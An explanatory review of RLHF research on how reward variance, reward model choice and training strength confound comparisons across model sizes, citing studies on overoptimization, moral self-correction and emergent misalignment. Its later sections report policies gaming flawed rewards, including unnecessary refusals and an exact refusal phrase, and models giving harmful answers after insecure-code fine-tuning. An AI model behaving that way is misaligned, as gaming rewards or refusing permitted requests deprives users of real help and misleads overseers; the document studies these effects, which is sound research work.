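Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the speed of learning depends on reward variance. This is the variance of the rewards of a policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The simplest case is a policy that stores one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the average reward is then

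$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

An answer has a large effect on the update only if the policy generates it fairly often and its reward is far from the average. The squared length of the whole gradient cannot exceed the reward variance, so low variance means a small gradient.

A small gradient at the start does not prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it cannot. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the RLHF objective are small as well. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

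$$\big(\text{initial reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold lower variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the true quality of the answers as well as for the reward model's scores.

It also holds no matter how accurate the reward model is. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and it doesn't measure the gap between their scores. A reward model that always scores the better answer 0.001 higher is perfectly accurate but gives the policy almost no gradient.

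The bound is less informative about policies of different sizes. Its constant depends on the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. That response may vary with size, so two policies with equal reward variance may learn at different speeds. The proof also assumes very small, plain gradient steps. In practice, Adam and reward normalization can enlarge the updates when variance is low, but they also enlarge the effect of errors in the scores.

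### Different starting policies, different best reward models

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" also proves that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally excellent answers, A and B, and many mediocre ones. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and B 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.36 under the reward model that favors A, but only 0.0004 under the one that favors B. The minimum training time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is almost ten times longer with the reward model that favors B. If the policy's probabilities for A and B are swapped, the reward model that favors B works better, even though the average quality of the policy's answers is the same.

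The theorem uses the simple policy with one number per answer, and its reward models are extreme. It shows that the best reward model can change with the policy, but not how often this happens or whether size is the cause.

Razin and colleagues first varied the reward model in their experiments. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers and used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true human preferences. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but scored them almost equally on half of the prompts. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones.

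After one epoch of training the 2.8B policy, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. With Pythia-1B, these correlations fell to 0.94 and 0.41. High variance speeds up learning, but if the reward model is inaccurate, the policy may quickly learn the wrong thing. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than variance alone, with correlations of 0.94 at 2.8B and 0.89 at 1B.

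Another set of experiments used four public reward models to train policies of about 1B and 3B parameters, with three runs for each combination. Some of the starting policies were versions that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and others were Meta's own instruction-tuned models, marked "Instruct". The ranges in this table cover the four reward models:

| Starting policy | Reward variance | Gain in true reward | Reward model with the largest gain |
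|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.11 to 0.18 | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.09 to 0.17 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.32 | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.27 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.12 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.10 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |

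In both fine-tuned model families, the best reward model differed between the smaller and larger policies. At Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the best reward model's lead over the runner-up was within the variation between runs, so it is too small to trust. But the 8B reward model was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B, and it was no longer ahead at 3B.

Earlier training affected reward variance more than model size did. Going from 1B to 3B lowered the variance by 14% to 21% in the fine-tuned Llama models, by 5% to 7% in the Instruct models, and hardly at all in Pythia. At 1B, the Instruct model had about half the variance of the fine-tuned model and gained less than half as much true reward. If models of different sizes also differ in how much earlier instruction training they had, comparing them could therefore show a large difference that has little to do with size.

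The variances in the table are relative. For each starting policy, the researchers rescaled every reward model so that its scores over all of that policy's answers had a standard deviation of 1. A variance of 0.5 means that half of the variance in score is between answers to the same prompt and half is between prompts. The rescaling makes it fair to compare reward models on one policy, but it hides any difference between policies in the raw spread of their scores. It also changes the effective KL penalty, because the coefficient is fixed at 0.05. If one policy's raw scores are half as spread out as another's, its rewards are scaled up twice as much relative to the penalty.

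### Seven policies trained with a 52B reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, has the widest comparison of policy sizes, with seven policies from 13M to 52B parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained with a 52B reward model, and in another, each trained with a reward model of its own size. To detect whether a policy was exploiting its reward model, the researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy with one and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores. This check can miss errors that both reward models share.

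With the shared 52B reward model, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. The relationship is linear because a small change of size $\delta$ in the policy's answer probabilities changes the reward in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. A policy that gains 1 unit of reward in its first 4 nats will therefore have gained 2 units at 16 nats.

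For small changes to the policy, the slope of the line cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's initial rewards. Aouad and colleagues derived the same limit for normally distributed rewards. Parallel lines therefore suggest either that the policies had a similar spread of initial rewards and came about equally close to their limits, or that differences in spread offset differences in how close they came.

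Bai and colleagues suggested that parallel lines might let developers predict a large policy's final reward from its initial score and a small policy's training curve. But the prediction also requires knowing how far the large policy will move. Parallel lines mean that the policies gained similar amounts of reward for a given increase in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but the same number of training steps may have moved them different distances.

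The KL penalty did little to equalize that distance. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 units of reward. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also capped answers at 32 tokens in these experiments, which limited how far a policy could diverge by writing longer answers.

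The smaller policies were harder to train stably, and the researchers cut some runs short. They suggest that small policies' answers were unlike those in the reward model's training data, almost all of which came from 52B models. They found it notable that policies more than fifty times smaller could still learn from this reward model. Their explanation for the instability is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting comparisons from small models. The learning rate may also have contributed, since each policy trained at 1% of its pretraining rate, which may not suit every size equally.

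Even when a reward model has been trained on answers in a large policy's style, it may rank that policy's best answers poorly. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Such pairs are harder to rank because good answers differ in subtler ways, the training data contained few excellent ones, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

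### Policies of 1.2B and 6B

Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies, first with a 12M reward model and then with a 3B one. They used a separate 6B reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of human judgment. It supplied the preferences for training the smaller reward models and measured the true quality of the policies' answers.

The 6B policy started with better answers and gained less true reward than the smaller policy. The true reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The gap between the training score and the true reward was also nearly the same for both, which suggests that they exploited the reward model to a similar extent. This held even with the 12M reward model, which was 1/500 the size of the 6B policy.

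A formula from the same paper helps interpret this. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true reward during reinforcement learning approximately follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ sets how quickly true reward rises at first and $b$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d_{\text{peak}}) = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

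If two policies peak at the same divergence, they have the same ratio $a/b$, and the one with the lower peak has a smaller $a$ and a smaller $b$. Under this formula, the 6B policy's curve is a flattened version of the 1.2B policy's. At any given KL divergence, the larger policy would then gain less from training.

The 6B policy also moved less in the same number of steps, as measured by KL divergence. Equal training therefore produced both less divergence and a smaller gain in true reward. Rafailov and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in DPO, where their 1B model moved furthest. The KL penalty cannot explain the difference in the PPO experiment, because Gao and colleagues set it to zero when they compared policy sizes. They did so after testing several penalties with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the training score but did not measurably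 improve true reward.

The researchers suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human-written examples used in fine-tuning, without learning any faster from the reward. Another possibility is that its answers are better and more consistent, so their rewards vary less and give the policy a smaller gradient, but the researchers did not measure this variance.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares only two policy sizes, mostly with default PPO settings, and warns that other settings might produce different trends. It also reports some evidence that its result on the KL penalty is particularly sensitive to the settings. The study is reasonable evidence that larger policies don't always exploit a weak reward model sooner, but it is too small to establish a law about policy size.

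### Why larger policies may gain less

A study with much larger policies also found that gains shrank with size. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies from 9B to 200B parameters with the same reward model and training strategy. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% at 9B to 1.9% at 200B. These figures appear to be percentage points, since one configuration of the 9B policy improved by an average of 4.5 points on the same tests.

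The gain may shrink with size partly because larger policies already solve more of the problems and have less room to improve, but this probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Before RLHF, the 9B policy averaged 32% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. For its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%. That seems too high for a 2024 model, since two of the tests were hard for the best models of the time.

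Hou and colleagues favor another explanation, which is that the reward model was too inaccurate to improve a strong policy. Part of their evidence comes from longer runs, in which the training reward kept rising while performance on most reasoning tests leveled off early.

Even if a reward model's errors are the same size for every policy, they can do more harm to a policy whose answers are similar in quality. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. When the policy learns to write answers that score one unit higher, the expected gain in true quality, as Gao and colleagues show, is

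$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the quality of a small policy's answers has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores one unit higher is 0.8 units better on average. If the standard deviation for a large policy is only 0.25, the same difference in score corresponds to an average improvement of 0.2 units. Hou and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1, so the large policy in this example would still get full-sized updates, but they would mostly follow the reward model's errors.

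The gains also shrank as policy size increased when the reward model had 200B parameters. This rules out the simple explanation that the 32B reward model was just too small for the 200B policy. Both reward models may still have had errors from the same training data, or even a 200B reward model may have been unable to tell a 200B policy's answers apart.

Training with checkable answers, where the reward has no such errors, also provides indirect support. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, larger policies reduced their error rate more when trained on the same mathematics problems, although the improvement in efficiency slowed at the largest sizes. The two studies used different models and measures, so this does not settle the question.

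The training settings are a third possible cause of the decline. Hou and colleagues worked mainly with the 9B policy and used the same training strategy for larger ones. If that strategy suited the 9B policy best, larger policies would gain less even with a perfect reward model. The results by policy size include the gain on tests but not how far each policy moved from its starting point. If the 200B policy moved very little, that would suggest the settings were too weak, whereas if it moved far and improved little, that would suggest the reward was poor. Without that measurement, the decline from 4.4 to 1.9 points is good evidence that this recipe helped larger policies less, but weak evidence that RLHF in general does.

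### When the larger policy peaks first

A newer experiment shows that policies of different sizes can be at different stages of overoptimization after equal training. Raychev and colleagues used 4B judges to train policies with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to write stories. They compared "answer-only" judges, which immediately name the better story, with "thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning first. A 32B judge, trained to predict which stories had received more votes on Reddit, then rated the policies.

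With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings. With the thinking judge, the 8B policy again reached the highest rating, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded period. A researcher comparing all four policies at step 460 would therefore see the 8B policy long after its peak and the two smallest close to theirs.

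This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' results, in which the larger policy moved more slowly and peaked at the same divergence as the smaller one. Raychev and colleagues compared policy sizes by training step, so their results do not directly contradict the earlier finding about divergence at the peak. But their larger policy needed fewer steps to reach its peak, while the larger policy in the earlier study would have needed more. The studies differ in their training methods, tasks and models, so neither pattern looks like a general rule.

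The choice of judge also mattered more for larger policies. Policies trained with the answer-only judge peaked 35 Elo points lower than those trained with the thinking judge at 0.6B, but 113 points higher at 1.7B, 135 at 4B and 302 at 8B. Yet thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. In a separate test, a partly trained thinking judge with 79% accuracy was more useful for training than a later version with 82%. Like the results of Razin and colleagues, these findings suggest that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well it will work with a particular policy.

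The preference for the answer-only judge may partly reflect the evaluation, because the 32B judge was itself answer-only and the judges used in training were trained on its preferences. When a different model compared stories from two of the 4B-policy settings, it chose those from the answer-only runs in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to favor either setting. The early peak at 8B may also depend on the 32B judge's preferences.

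### How much training the preference data can support

The amount of preference data also limits how far training remains useful. Aouad and colleagues combined this with their limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the reward gained with a KL budget of $K$ nats. If the preference data contain $M$ comparisons, the average true reward can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It is a simplified measure of how well comparisons from some prompts carry over to others.

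The limit has two parts because a policy needs both a KL budget large enough to let it change and data that show which answers are good. If the budget is small, the policy cannot concentrate on those answers. A large budget lets it do so fully, but any further change follows differences that the data provide no information about. The researchers therefore recommend a KL budget of around $\log(pM)$.

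If there are 100,000 comparisons and $p$ is 1%, the data term is about 7.6 nats, so raising the budget from 7.6 to 20 nats does not raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, to the data term.

To test the effect of data, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the source of true preferences and trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they sampled many answers from a fixed 4B policy, picked the one the model scored highest and recorded the best true reward they could reach this way. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the results for the 0.6B reward model. It also explained at least 94% in their other tests, which added noise to the preferences, used larger reward models or reweighted the answers instead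 of picking one. Extending training by adding comparisons therefore takes a lot of data, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range.

When training a reward model, the number of distinct comparisons seems to matter more than the number of passes over them. Gao and colleagues found that training for four epochs instead of one did not improve the resulting answers, while one epoch on four times as much data improved them substantially.

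The law does not include policy size, but it suggests two ways a shared reward model can affect large and small policies differently. If a larger policy's answers vary half as much in true quality as a smaller policy's, its maximum gain is half as large at the same KL budget. And if the comparisons come from large models, fewer of them may be relevant to a small policy. In the formula, reducing $p$ tenfold lowers the data term by about 2.3 nats. A KL budget that is reasonable for the large policy could then be too high for the small one.

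These figures do not carry over directly to RLHF, because Aouad and colleagues selected answers from an existing policy rather than training one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than such selection to reach a similar improvement, so the same divergence in nats does not correspond to the same improvement under both methods.

### Scaling the reward model with the policy

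Giving each policy a reward model of its own size means that small policies train with worse reward models. Bai and colleagues tested this setup in their other set of runs, and the small policies eventually scored poorly on the 52B reward model. Larger reward models were also better at detecting differences between policies and harder to exploit.

The formula for overoptimization shows how this can change a trend across sizes. When Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and enlarged the reward model, $a$ stayed about the same and $b$ fell. Suppose $a = 1$, and $b$ is 1/2 for a small reward model and 1/3 for a large one. The true reward then peaks at 7 nats with the small reward model and at 55 nats with the large one, where the peak is 1.8 times as high. If researchers trained every matched pair to 30 nats, the small policy would be far past its peak while the large one would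 still be improving. The policies would appear to respond differently to RLHF even if the difference came entirely from their reward models.

The size of the reward model matters when the policy stays the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B. The 72B reward model gave the best results on a style-corrected chat benchmark. With the 7B reward model, the policy's score rose largely because its answers got longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was around 3% higher with the 72B reward model, but programming results differed by less than 1%.

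A larger reward model can improve results on some tests and worsen them on others. With four sampled answers per prompt, Hou and colleagues' 9B policy gained an average of 2.8 points on the three reasoning tests when trained with a 9B reward model and 4.5 points with a 32B one. On a test of general chat quality, the 9B reward model did better. They suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences. Matching the reward model's size to the policy's could therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger policy on one behavior and hide it on another.

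Using reward models of different sizes also makes other parts of the recipe harder to compare. The reward models can have different score scales and, as Ivison and colleagues found, different best values of $\beta$. Even KL divergence becomes a less consistent measure of dose. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less divergence, so the same number of nats can correspond to more improvement in the pair with the better reward model.

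In the story-writing study, Raychev and colleagues fitted separate terms for policy size and judge size, which gives a rough idea of how much matching the two could distort a size trend. With answer-only judges, each doubling of policy size was associated with 176 more Elo points, and each doubling of judge size with 136 more. By this fit, doubling both together would add 312 points, 44% of them from the larger judge. The fit covers few combinations and does not average over repeated runs, so the exact share is uncertain. Using one judge for every policy would remove the effect of judge size from the trend, but the policies would still differ in how much they could gain from that judge and how soon they began to exploit it.

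## When a trend across model sizes is really a trend in training strength

When the largest of several models trained with the same recipe flatters users most, the reason may be stronger training rather than size. This could also explain several published safety trends, though the evidence rarely shows how much of each trend it accounts for.

### Two routes from size to behavior

A trend across model sizes at fixed settings mixes an effect of size with an effect of training strength if two conditions hold. First, training the same model more strongly would change the behavior being measured. Second, the same settings train models of different sizes by different amounts, as happened in some of the experiments on learning rates, KL penalties, data and reward models.

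The same problem can arise between datasets. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning on two datasets of different sizes with the same batch size and number of epochs. The model fine-tuned on the larger dataset is trained for more steps, so a difference in safety between the two models could come from the content of the data or the number of steps.

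To write the argument as a formula, let $N$ be the model size, $R$ the recipe and $D(N,R)$ the dose that the recipe gives a model of that size. The behavior is then

$$B = f\big(N,\, D(N,R)\big)$$

Here the dose needs a measure other than the behavior under study, such as KL divergence, or the formula would be circular. With the recipe fixed, a small change in size changes the behavior by

$$\frac{dB}{dN} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial N} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial N}$$

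The first term is the direct effect of size, which is how the behavior would change with size if the dose stayed the same. The second is the effect of size through dose. It equals the behavior's sensitivity to dose times the change in dose with size, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A same-recipe comparison measures the total effect, which is the sum of the two terms.

Consider an invented example in which a model flatters users in 10% of its answers, plus 20 percentage points for each unit of dose. Size does not appear in this rule, so its direct effect is zero. The trend then depends entirely on the doses:

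| Doses at the three sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5 and 2 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2, 1.5 and 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.5 at every size | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Two groups with different recipes could therefore report opposite trends from the same starting models, even if both measured correctly. A flat trend can also hide a direct effect of size. If each step up in size lowered flattery by 10 points at any given dose, doses of 1, 1.5 and 2 would still give 30% at all three sizes.

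When models of different sizes respond differently to the same dose, we can't uniquely split the total effect of size into a direct effect and an effect through dose. Suppose both models have a flattery rate of 10% before training, and each unit of dose adds 10 points in the small model and 20 in the large one. If the recipe gives the small model a dose of 1 and the large model a dose of 2, their flattery rates are 20% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. The gap would be 10 points if both had a dose of 1, and 20 points if both had a dose of 2. The direct effect is therefore either a third or two thirds of the total, depending on the dose at which we compare the models.

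### Total effects, direct effects and confounding

A developer may reasonably care only about the total effect. If it plans to use one recipe on whichever size it releases, it needs to know how each resulting model will behave, and a same-recipe comparison shows this. In the invented example, the large model does flatter users more often after training with the first recipe.

The result may not apply to other recipes, even though a claim such as "larger models flatter more" sounds general. The total effect could reverse under a different learning rate or a longer run. Developers also often adjust their recipes to model size, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's learning rates, so a comparison at identical settings may describe models that they would never release.

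A more technical objection, which is correct, is that dose is a mediator rather than a confounder, because size affects the dose and the dose affects behavior. A confounder would influence both size and behavior, or at least vary with size without being caused by it. Removing the influence of dose therefore gives an estimate of the direct effect of size, not a corrected estimate of the total effect. Researchers need to say which effect they are estimating, and a study that measures the total effect and interprets it as the direct one is still mistaken.

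Adjusting for a mediator such as dose can also create a false effect of size. Suppose larger models tend to get higher doses, and good pretraining data both raise the dose and reduce flattery. Among models with the same dose, the smaller ones would then tend to have better data, and so would flatter less. A researcher who compared only these models could wrongly conclude that size increases flattery.

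Ordinary confounding is common when researchers compare released models instead of training their own. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) compared five Qwen models with 2B to 14B parameters from three generations of RLHF training, and found that larger models resisted sycophancy more strongly. But the two highest scores came from Qwen2.5 models (19.3 at 14B and 13.7 at 7B), and the two lowest came from Qwen3.5 models (6.4 at 4B and 2.6 at 2B). The fifth model, Qwen3-4B, scored 13.1, about twice as high as the Qwen3.5 model of the same size and almost as high as the 7B model. The larger model scored higher within both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, so size may still matter, but the effects of size and generation mostly cannot be separated in the trend across all five models. Training every size with one recipe removes this confounding, but the same recipe can still train different sizes by different amounts.

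### Moral self-correction from 810M to 175B

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an early Anthropic study, varied both model size and the amount of RLHF training. It tested whether models could avoid biased answers when prompted to. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters, on the same human feedback data, and tested each after 50 steps of RLHF and then every 100 steps from 100 to 1,000.

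"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" gives two reasons for varying the number of RLHF steps. RLHF was becoming a popular way to reduce harmful behavior, so its effects deserved more study. Earlier work had also found that, for a model of a given size, the amount of RLHF could substantially change its measured personality, political preferences and harmfulness, so it was important to control for.

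The first of the three tasks, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that one cannot tell. The bias score is 0 if the answers don't lean toward stereotypes and 1 if they all follow them. After 800 training steps, and without any instruction to avoid bias, the score stayed near 0 until models reached 22B parameters, then rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. At 175B, asking the model to avoid stereotypes lowered the score by about 43%, and having it reason first as well brought the reduction to about 84%.

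The second task, Winogender, asks for the missing pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. The researchers measured how closely a model's probability of choosing a female pronoun followed the real share of women in each occupation. After 50 steps, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. An instruction to avoid gender bias lowered it only in models of 22B and above. When reasoning was added to the instruction, the correlation was close to 0 at 175B.

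In the third task, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. After 800 steps, models below 52B treated Black and white students almost equally, with or without a simple instruction to be fair. Larger models did not, and the direction of their bias depended on the prompt.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22B parameters and typically improves with more size and more RLHF. Their admissions results also show that a size trend can depend strongly on the length of training. When instructed to be fair, the 175B model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting Black students after 50 RLHF steps. It showed no difference by race at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to recommend admitting Black students. Additional steps had much less effect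 on the smaller models. Comparing model sizes could therefore suggest that larger models discriminate against Black students if done after 50 steps, or in favor of them if done after 1,000.

Comparing model sizes after the same number of training steps does not control for training strength. In their self-correction study, Ganguli and colleagues do not report how far each model moved from its starting point or how much reward it gained. For training details, they cite earlier papers, including one by Bai and colleagues, who set each policy's learning rate to 1% of its pretraining rate. If Ganguli and colleagues used the same rule, the size of each step probably differed between models.

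On Winogender, unequal doses of RLHF are unlikely to explain the 22B threshold. More steps had no clear effect at any model size, and differences in dose can't produce the trend if dose doesn't affect the behavior. This doesn't rule out an effect within the first 50 steps, because the researchers tested no earlier checkpoint. The later measurements were also noisier, since models with more RLHF tended to put nearly all their probability on either male or female pronouns.

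Unequal training strength is a more plausible explanation on BBQ, where more RLHF generally reduced bias, with the largest reduction at 175B. The smaller models may have learned less from each step and needed more than 1,000 steps, or they may have been unable to learn to self-correct at all. The scoring could also explain the trend, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias even without the instruction, so there was little to correct. Even a model that picks at random among the three options scores near 0 for bias, because it follows stereotypes about as often as it contradicts them, though it is right only a third of the time.

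### A lower threshold in smaller models

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, put the threshold at 3.8B parameters instead of 22B. They used Winogender and four of BBQ's nine categories, with similar prompts. Every model they tested with at least 3.8B parameters gave fairer answers when asked to, while the 1B model sometimes got worse. The 355M and 774M models could not answer in the required format.

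Training explains at least part of the difference between the two studies. The earlier one used a single RLHF program for all eight sizes, whereas Liu and colleagues used models from four families:

| Size | Model |
|---|---|
| 355M and 774M | GPT-2 |
| 1B | OLMo |
| 3.8B | Phi-3 |
| 7B, 13B and 70B | Llama 2 |

GPT-2 and the 1B OLMo are pretrained models without instruction training, while the 3.8B Phi-3 had both instruction and safety training. The apparent threshold between 1B and 3.8B therefore coincides with a change in training. Phi-3 outperformed the 70B Llama 2 on BBQ, which is hard to explain by size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training. They also acknowledge that no open model family covered their whole range of sizes with the same architecture and training procedure.

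The evaluations also differed. On BBQ, Liu and colleagues measured the share of "can't tell" answers. A model that guesses at random scores about 33% on this measure, which leaves plenty of room to improve, but it has almost no room to improve on Ganguli and colleagues' bias score.

On Winogender, Liu and colleagues measured fairness by counting answers that began with "they", "their" or "them". Suppose an instruction raises a model's use of these pronouns from 20% to 60% for every occupation, and the model still divides its remaining answers between male and female pronouns in the same proportions as before. Its fairness score triples, which Liu and colleagues would count as successful self-correction. But its probability of choosing a female pronoun halves for every occupation, so the correlation between that probability and real employment, which Ganguli and colleagues measured, doesn't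 change.

Both the training and the evaluation changed between the two papers, so we cannot tell how much each change lowered the threshold. The papers do show that 22B is not a general minimum, since a well-trained 3.8B model can improve its answers on at least one reasonable version of the test. Neither paper shows whether Anthropic's smaller models would have passed that version, or the original one after stronger training.

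### Recent safety studies

Studies from 2026 still differ in what they hold fixed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often models exploit a flawed reward. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training it takes to correct several unwanted behaviors. All three used LoRA for their main experiments across sizes:

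| Study | Models | Same at every size | Different between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 32B | Learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶), β (0.04), epochs (5), LoRA rank (16) | Numerical precision during SFT |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, 4B to 671B | Examples (5,400), epochs (1), batch size (128), LoRA rank (32) | Learning rate, model family, earlier post-training |
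| Canale | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Learning rate (10⁻⁴), batch size (32), LoRA rank (16) | Number of examples needed to reach a target |

### Reward hacking in vision-language models

Yao and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards depended mainly on whether the model refused, and ignored whether its answer was correct. After training with this reward, a larger model classified 42.6% of the 2B model's responses as reward hacking, such as unnecessary refusals. The share was 33.2% at 4B, 19.1% at 8B and 18.3% at 32B. With a second reward, which also compared responses with a reference answer, the share was lower at every size: 25.5% at 2B and 11.9% at 32B, for example.

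The learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs were the same throughout, but the researchers do not report how far each policy moved. The 32B model may have hacked less because it was better at the task, or partly because the recipe changed it less. Under the first reward, it gave worse responses than its own SFT version in 54.9% of comparisons. On a ten-point scale, average quality fell by 0.64 points at 32B and 0.98 at 2B. These results rule out that the 32B model barely changed, but it may still have changed less than the smaller models did. The 2B model was also the only one whose weights the researchers stored in 4-bit numbers during SFT, so its starting point differed in more than size.

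A second experiment by the same researchers shows that the trend depends on the recipe. They used an extreme reward that gave the most points for one exact refusal phrase, and compared three reinforcement learning algorithms at 2B, 4B and 8B. With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all three sizes. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, it stayed between 67% and 68%. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. A researcher using only DAPO would report that size protects against hacking, while one using GRPO or RLOO would find little effect. The experiment cannot show whether differences in training strength caused this, because an algorithm can also change which behaviors a model learns.

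*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms changed with model size in Qwen2.5 models up to 7B. In experiments for *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when reward hacking will begin, changing either the model size or the learning rate shifted the onset. At the same training step, one model may therefore have started reward hacking while another has not.

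### Emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They had another model rate the alignment of both versions' answers to unrelated prompts from 0 to 10, and used the gap in ratings to measure emergent misalignment. Across the 12 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size they estimated at 200B, the gap grew with model size (correlation 0.67). Only two open models, Qwen3-235B and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a significant gap in both of their training runs.

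The researchers set each model's learning rate using what they call established scaling heuristics, but they do not list the rates. The omission matters because emergent misalignment was very sensitive to the learning rate. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. That 1.8-point drop is larger than the whole gap at Qwen3-235B, which averaged 1.1 points. Without the individual rates, readers cannot tell whether the heuristics strengthened or weakened the size trend.

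The time at which misalignment appeared also differed between models. In the runs that ended with a significant gap, the last checkpoint without one was:

| Model | Last safe step out of 40 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 8 in both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 and 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 36 |

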